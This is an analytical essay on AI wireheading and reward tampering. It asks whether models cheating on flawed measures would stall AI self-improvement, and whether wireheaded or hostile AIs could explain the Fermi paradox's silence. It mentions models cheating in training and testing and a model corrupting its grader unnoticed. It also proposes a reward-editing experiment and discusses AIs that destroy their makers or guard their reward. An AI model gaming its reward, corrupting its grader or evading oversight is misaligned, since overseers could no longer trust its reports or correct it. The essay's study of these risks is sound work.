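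Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much cheating by models slows the research.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks that staff give them. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning what to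 delegate.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about the company's own work. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI is automating some parts of it. The case against a stall doesn't depend on which company is more typical, because a lack of significant acceleration doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

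These figures also help test the prediction that the safety valve would hold AIs at a middling level. If exploiting flawed measures is enough to trigger the valve, the prediction has failed, because models have cheated in training and testing for years and developers have still produced more capable successors. If only wireheading triggers it, the figures are less decisive, because there is no clear case of a leading model wireheading in training, so we can't tell what would have followed.

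### Why people prevent a stall

Cheating hasn't stopped progress, largely because developers test each model on tasks whose scores the model doesn't control. A model that earned a high reward in training but did badly on those tasks would stand out. Developers can then repair the grader, as Lenat repaired Eurisko, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

An agent doing research after training usually has no live reward signal to tamper with, because its developers have stopped updating it. It writes code or runs experiments because of what it learned earlier. Even if it cares about reward, it can act only on what it believes a grader would reward. So it can help build a better model without choosing between its own reward and its own improvement.

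People also still choose the direction of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) states that people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Fortune reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour category needed at least one human intervention. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although some researchers saw early signs of this.

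The same evidence is therefore of little use for predicting what an AI in control of its own reward would do. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI would look much the same if every current model would wirehead given access to its reward but none had that access. To find out, researchers would need an AI that could control its reward and whose improvement depended on its own choices rather than on a company's next training run.

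The question may soon become practical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. As people do less of the research, they may have fewer chances to notice that a model has corrupted its grader. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which would make a false reading harder to spot.

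Researchers could test this choice on a small scale by giving an agent one way to edit its reward and another to improve its own planning, and varying how many steps each takes. If sceptics are right that tampering always takes less effort, the agent should edit its reward even when the reward is well guarded. If the effort of getting past the guard matters as much as the simple model suggests, the agent should improve its planning first once the guard is strong enough.

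## Wireheading as an explanation for the silence of the universe

No laboratory has yet tested an AI that controls its own reward and can choose whether to improve itself. Older civilizations elsewhere, if they exist, may have built such machines long ago, but astronomers have found no sign of anyone. Supporters of the wireheading argument sometimes cite this absence as evidence, because it is what we might expect if advanced minds tamper with their rewards instead of expanding into space.

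### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, so even if civilizations rarely arise, there should be many of them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes the paradox as the conflict between this expectation and the apparently lifeless universe we observe. Settling the whole galaxy would take around 10 million years by most estimates, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a single civilization that set out long ago could have reached every star by now, including ours.

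Radio silence by itself means little. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that an observer could detect the typical radiation of present-day humanity from only about 59 light-years away, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. A civilization that stayed on its home planet would be hard to see whether or not it had wireheaded. It is more puzzling that no civilization seems to have spread. None has visibly settled our part of the galaxy, and a survey of 100,000 other galaxies found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.

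The "Great Filter" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever step or steps stop nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilization. The filter might be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if something such as wireheading stops nearly all civilizations like ours from reaching other stars.

### Civilizations lost in pleasure

The idea that a civilization might lose itself in artificial pleasure is older than Olds's experiments on rats. In the 1930s, according to The Conversation, the novelist Olaf Stapledon described an alien people who wear skullcaps that stimulate the brain directly. Broadcasters use the skullcaps to transmit embraces, banquets and motor races, and inventors then devise a way for people to retire to bed for life and do nothing but receive programmes. Nationalists, religious believers and many industrialists oppose this, and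 some of them help to provoke a world war.

In his 1964 book *Summa Technologiae*, Stanisław Lem linked Olds's rats to cinema, pornography and Disneyland. He called virtual reality "phantomatics" and suggested that technological civilizations might cut themselves off from reality and become "encysted" in simulated pleasures. Lem and later writers offered this as a reason why telescopes find no spacefaring aliens, since a pleasant simulation avoids the difficulty and risk of exploration.

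The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made a similar suggestion at a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials. He saw hippies' drug use as a prelude to civilizations withdrawing into meditation and intoxication. According to The Conversation, people in each era fit the story to their own anxieties, and an idea this old and persistent may be a preconception rather than a conclusion from evidence.

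The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) proposed a mechanism in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*. He argues that evolved minds never pursue reproductive success directly, but follow cues that used to go along with it, such as the taste of nourishing food or the appearance of a healthy mate. Technology can improve a species' real prospects, but it is even better at producing the cues alone. Soft drinks cost less than fresh juice, and watching the sitcom *Friends* takes less effort than having real friends. Similarly, colonizing the galaxy would be much harder than pretending to have done it in a *Star Wars* film.

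Miller calls this the "Great Temptation". He thinks the fakes improve faster than psychological resistance to them can evolve, so most intelligent species gradually die out as they spend more on their pleasures and less on their children. His evidence comes mostly from the consumer culture of 2005. For example, he notes that the most patents went to firms such as IBM, Intel and Sony rather than Boeing, and takes this as a sign of a shift from physical invention to virtual entertainment, though spacecraft need computer chips too.

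Miller's examples are also closer to exploiting a flawed measure than to wireheading. A soft drink tastes nourishing when it isn't, but it leaves the sense of taste intact. A species hooked on entertainment might keep wanting better games, and therefore more computing power and energy to run them. Only a direct and lasting form of pleasure, like that from Stapledon's skullcaps, would leave the species wanting nothing more.

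Selection is a more serious problem, and Miller concedes it. Some personality differences are heritable, so lineages that resist the temptation will last longer and have more children. He expects these "practical-minded breeders" to inherit the Earth. He thinks similar aliens may have inherited a few other planets, but even a few would be enough to start settling the galaxy.

The recovery could be quick by cosmic standards. Suppose one person in a million resists in a population of 8 billion, and these 8,000 people and their descendants double in number every 35 years. After 20 doublings, or 700 years, there would be 8 billion of them. That delay is negligible compared with the 10 million years needed to settle the galaxy.

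Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, also think natural selection would probably prevent wireheading from ending a civilization's development. They observe that most people know about opiates and could get them but have no interest in trying them. They are less sure that humanity would have enough time to adapt, because new ways to stimulate the brain might spread too quickly. Some of these, such as plants engineered to produce drugs, might survive a social collapse. Still, they think wireheading is unlikely to cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time.

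A defender could reply that the survivors might not be interested in space travel. Miller expects them to value hard work, child-rearing and care for the environment, and such people might prefer to stay at home. But then their values, rather than wireheading, would explain the silence.

Khan, in *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*, suggests that beings able to "re-wire" themselves would move into virtual worlds and reprogram their goals until there was no chance of their wanting to leave. Omohundro's argument about goal preservation applies here too, since beings who wanted to explore the galaxy would have a reason to refuse goals that would stop them.

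### Machines that stop before they spread

Selection needs a population whose members vary and reproduce. A single AI in charge of a whole planet might have no rivals or descendants, so the main objection to the pleasure version of the idea may not apply to the machine version, though other objections do.

Raiden (2016), in the LessWrong post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposes that most advanced AIs are unstable. The post doesn't mention wireheading. Its examples of instability are an AI whose utility function changes whenever the AI looks at it, an AI with a self-contradictory utility function, and an AI that fails when its goals no longer fit what it has learned about the world. Most such AIs would crash. But developers trying to fix them might produce one that was stable enough to become powerful and still unstable enough to destroy itself and its makers.

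Raiden finds this explanation appealing because it depends little on how a civilization behaves. Not every species would threaten itself with nuclear weapons, but any advancing civilization would probably develop AI and could get it wrong despite good intentions. One commenter calls this a very strong claim to make from a single known civilization. Another points out that many humans already fear AI, so other species might decide not to build it, and thinks the filter is more likely to be something that most industrial species do and nobody fears.

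Wireheading fits that description better than a hostile AI does, since a machine that only maintains its own reward counter looks like a failed product rather than a threat. But this also makes it a weaker filter, because the universe stays silent only if neither the AI nor its makers expand. Suppose a civilization hands its industry and research to an AI, which sets its reward to the maximum and stops working. Unlike Raiden's unstable AI, which destroys its makers, this one leaves them alive, and they can switch it off, build another or go on without one.

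Alexey Turchin, replying to Raiden, objected that an AI might launch von Neumann probes before it crashed. These machines travel to other stars and build copies of themselves there. If their design never changed, whatever made the AI crash would not affect them, and they would keep spreading. Turchin added that the people who built the AI might survive its failure and navigate starships without it.

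Raiden gave three answers about the probes. An AI might never build them, because it would lead the expansion itself. It might destroy itself long before it could build them, since an unstable AI would become less stable with each modification. Or the probes might need so much intelligence that they risked wireheading, like the AI that sent them.

These answers work less well for wireheading. An AI with easy access to its reward might stop before it could build a starship, but a well-guarded reward can give an AI a reason to become more capable first. The probes would wirehead only if they sought reward themselves. A probe that followed a fixed program would have no reward to tamper with, though it might be too simple to deal with unexpected problems.

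In later comments on Bach's Lebowski theorem, Turchin doubted that all advanced civilizations or AIs wirehead themselves. If a civilization contains many advanced minds, those that don't wirehead will be under Darwinian pressure, and eventually the survivors will be minds that can explore space without wireheading. Turchin suggested that they might be limited, specialized minds with unusual ways of thinking. Selection can therefore also prevent universal wireheading among AIs, wherever there are many of them. It can't do this with a single AI that has eliminated its rivals, but an AI able to eliminate them has already become very capable.

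### How reliable the filter would have to be

Wireheading can explain the silence by itself only if it stops almost every civilization. Sandberg and colleagues note that a mechanism destroying only 99% of civilizations would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox.

Suppose that 10,000 civilizations have arisen in our galaxy, and that each has a 0.999 probability of stopping before it spreads, independently of the others. On average, ten would get through. The chance that all of them stop is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. For an even chance of silence, each would need a probability of stopping of about 0.99993, which means about one in 14,000 would get through.

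| Number of civilizations | Chance that all stop, if each stops with probability 0.999 | Probability each needs for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.9931 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.9993 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99993 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.9999993 |

Wireheading explains the silence most easily when there were few civilizations to begin with, but then there is also less silence to explain.

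When Turchin insisted that a solution must work in every instance, Raiden replied that it only has to work often enough that an empty sky isn't incredibly unlikely. That is correct but doesn't lower the requirement much. Raiden would not be too surprised if none of 100,000 AIs launched a successful probe before crashing. For even a 50% chance of that outcome, each AI would need about a 99.9993% chance of failing. A civilization can also build another AI after its first one wireheads. If 10,000 civilizations each built a hundred AIs, there would be a million chances for one to avoid wireheading.

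These calculations assume that each civilization's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a shared cause, some general truth about minds that makes every advanced civilization stop, and that otherwise each stops independently with a probability of 0.999. The chance of silence is then slightly above 10%, more than 2,000 times the chance without a shared cause. Sandberg and colleagues make the same distinction about failures to detect aliens. Many observations can make up for independent failures, but not for a systematic fault that affects every observation.

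Wireheading could plausibly have the same cause in every civilization, because Ring and Orseau's reasoning about reward maximizers is mathematical and would hold in any galaxy. But it applies only to agents that maximize reward, and civilizations might differ in whether they train AIs with rewards, whether those AIs come to seek reward, and how well they guard the reward signal. Even if each civilization had only a one in 1,000 chance of avoiding wireheading, some among 10,000 civilizations would almost certainly avoid it, so a shared tendency of that strength would not be enough to explain the silence.

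Wireheading might instead be one filter among several. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that there may be no single Great Filter, only the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe. If wireheading stopped 99% of 10,000 civilizations, about 100 would remain. If other dangers then had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of these, the chance that none survived would be about 90%. Wireheading could therefore be very common without being universal. This is the most plausible role for it, but it gives little help to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, whose argument requires it to be universal.

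### Whether a wireheaded AI would stay at home

A hostile AI is a poor candidate for the Great Filter because it would itself be an expanding civilization. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), develops Hanson's remark that the disaster stopping civilizations "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". If such AIs regularly replaced their makers and spread through space, we would see them, or they would already have destroyed us. The more confident people are that the filter is ahead of us, the less they should expect expanding AIs to be the main danger.

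A commenter on the post notes that a wireheading AI could be an exception if it had no use for resources outside its own solar system. The commenter still thinks AI is probably not the filter, because there would be many such AIs and some would expand.

Another commenter imagines an AI with orders to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It wireheads everyone, works out how to blow up the sun, and shuts down because its task is complete. Someone replied that an AI that maximizes its chance of success would not stop there, because it could with little effort send out probes to gather resources and make sure the job was finished. An AI that has taken control of its own reward has a similar reason to keep acting.

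Commenters disagree about how much matter and energy a wireheading AI would gather. One holds that gathering them helps with almost any goal, so an AI will do it unless its designers penalize it. Another says this is true only if the goal requires additional energy and has no small, bounded condition for success. A reward counter at its maximum is bounded in size and needs little power, but there is no limit to how long it could stay there.

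Whether the AI expands therefore depends partly on how much it discounts future rewards. Suppose it values a reward 0.1% less for each year of delay. A reward 10,000 years away is then worth only about 0.005% as much as an immediate one. If a probe needs 10,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, this AI has almost no reason to send one. It might fortify its own solar system and do nothing more, which is the strongest argument that a wireheaded AI could exist without anyone seeing it. An AI that did not discount future rewards would have reason to deal with threats millions of years away.

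Such an AI might be able to expand without our noticing. Using the energy of whole stars gives off heat that can be detected from far away, but a few backups and guards would need far less energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would carry about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large nuclear power station generates in about half a day. Probes at this speed could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, and telescopes would probably miss them.

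Quiet expansion would explain why we see no sign of a wireheaded AI, but not why nothing has interfered with us. If such an AI had posted guards throughout the galaxy to protect its reward, a young technological species would be an obvious future risk. The guards may consider us harmless or may not have noticed us, but it is simpler to suppose that they are not here.

A hostile AI might also go unnoticed because it spreads so fast. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* calculates that a wave of machines moving at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind its own light. Anyone in its path would have little time to see it coming, so we could easily be living in one of the places it has not reached. Another commenter objects that if civilizations were common and spread this way, they would soon fill all available space. Most civilizations that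 saw an empty sky would then have appeared much earlier than we did.

### Other explanations

Hanson's own recent work uses the opposite view of our place in time to explain the silence. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculate that humanity has appeared surprisingly early, because many stars will last far longer than the sun and advanced life should become more likely with time. They explain this with "loud" or "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. Once these civilizations fill the universe, there is no room for newcomers, so any civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

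"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe, and that we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, we don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. They have therefore already reached most of the places from which they could be seen, and civilizations like ours can't arise there.

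This account requires some civilizations to expand, so it rules out universal wireheading but is compatible with widespread wireheading. The model allows for "quiet" civilizations that never become loud, and wireheading could be one reason they stay quiet. However, Hanson and colleagues find that quiet civilizations must also be rare unless hardly any of them become loud. To expect even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy, we would have to assume that fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes loud.

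Sandberg and colleagues argue that the silence needs no special explanation. They give a simplified example in which the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations and almost certainly isn't empty. But if each factor could be anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very small factors can make the product tiny.

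The factors that determine how many civilizations exist are highly uncertain, above all how often life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on current science and finds a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before taking the silence into account. Taking it into account raises the figure to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations are included. The corresponding range for the observable universe is 39% to 85%.

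*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI destroys civilizations before they settle more than one planet. AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might eliminate its makers, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett estimates that civilizations able to communicate by radio last only 100 to 200 years. If, optimistically, one arises in the galaxy every hundred years, only one or two exist at any time.

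That would explain why we hear no radio signals, but it doesn't explain as well why nobody has spread. If one civilization arose every hundred years, 10 million would have arisen in the past billion years. For an even chance that none of them expanded, each would need a probability of about 0.99999993 of failing to expand. Garrett also grants that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, so a superintelligence that had killed its makers could spread without them. Wireheading could explain why it didn't, if the AI then lost interest in everything but its reward. But this would have to happen nearly every time, and the AI would also have to refrain from expanding to protect that reward.

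Ivliev places the filter before the point where AI can run, repair and extend industry in space with little help from its makers. After that point, probes would cost so little that some civilizations would surely send them as backups against disaster, even if most of their activity turned inward. Ivliev expresses this as the condition pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster at home, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the backups. For no civilization to send probes, every one would have to see no risk or place no value on its long-term survival.

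This is a good argument against the idea that every civilization retreats into simulations. It is weaker against a wireheaded AI that heavily discounts future reward, for which V could be very small. But Ivliev's argument requires only a few civilizations to value the future. Since we have found no probes, Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilization in our part of the galaxy reached this stage. Ivliev also expects any expansion to be small and hard to see, and recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for old machines.

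*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) suggests that advanced societies gain too little from extra resources to colonize whole galaxies. A wirehead that is already nearly certain of keeping its reward would also gain little from expanding. Both explanations also require expansion to use more resources than the small remaining gain is worth. Ivliev's probes cast doubt on that because they would need few resources.

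### How much the silence can prove

Silence supports the wireheading argument only to the extent that it is more likely if the argument is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives the argument a 5% chance of being true before considering the silence, and assume for now that silence is certain if the argument is true. The less likely they think silence would be if the argument were false, the more it should raise their estimate.

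| Chance of silence if the wireheading argument is false | Chance that the argument is true, after observing silence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 52% | 9% |
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

The first row describes someone who is almost sure that the galaxy would otherwise be full of visible civilizations. For them, the silence is powerful evidence. The second row uses Sandberg and colleagues' estimate that we had a 52% chance of being alone anyway, so the silence raises the probability only from 5% to 9%. Nearly all the strength of the evidence therefore comes from the belief that civilizations are common, which has nothing to do with reward.

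Even 9% is too high, because the wireheading argument doesn't make silence certain. It predicts that reward-seeking AIs will stop improving themselves, but their makers might still travel to other stars, and a wireheaded AI might expand to protect its reward. Suppose there is a 48% chance that other civilizations have arisen in the galaxy. If they have, suppose the chance that they all stay out of sight is 20% if the wireheading argument is true and 10% if it is false. The chance of silence is then 62% if the argument is true and 57% if it is false, so observing silence raises the probability that the argument is true from 5% to 5.4%.

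Sandberg and colleagues also calculate how much the silence should change each of their estimates. Their median estimate of the share of planets where life begins falls by a factor of at least 7, and by a factor of about 10^37 when they account for the absence of any settlement. Their median estimate of how long detectable civilizations last falls by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon die out or whether interstellar travel is impossible.

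They note that this could change if the share of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain. Someone who takes universal wireheading seriously might say that it is, because the share could be practically zero. But that claim would need evidence about AI, since the silence alone can't show that wireheading is why the share is low.

Finding primitive life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would make it less likely that life is rare, and so strengthen the case for a filter ahead of us. But it would support nuclear war, engineered viruses and unstable AI as explanations for the silence, as well as wireheading. If the silence is as likely under those other explanations together as under wireheading, someone who gave the wireheading argument a 5% chance before considering the silence should still give it 5% afterwards.
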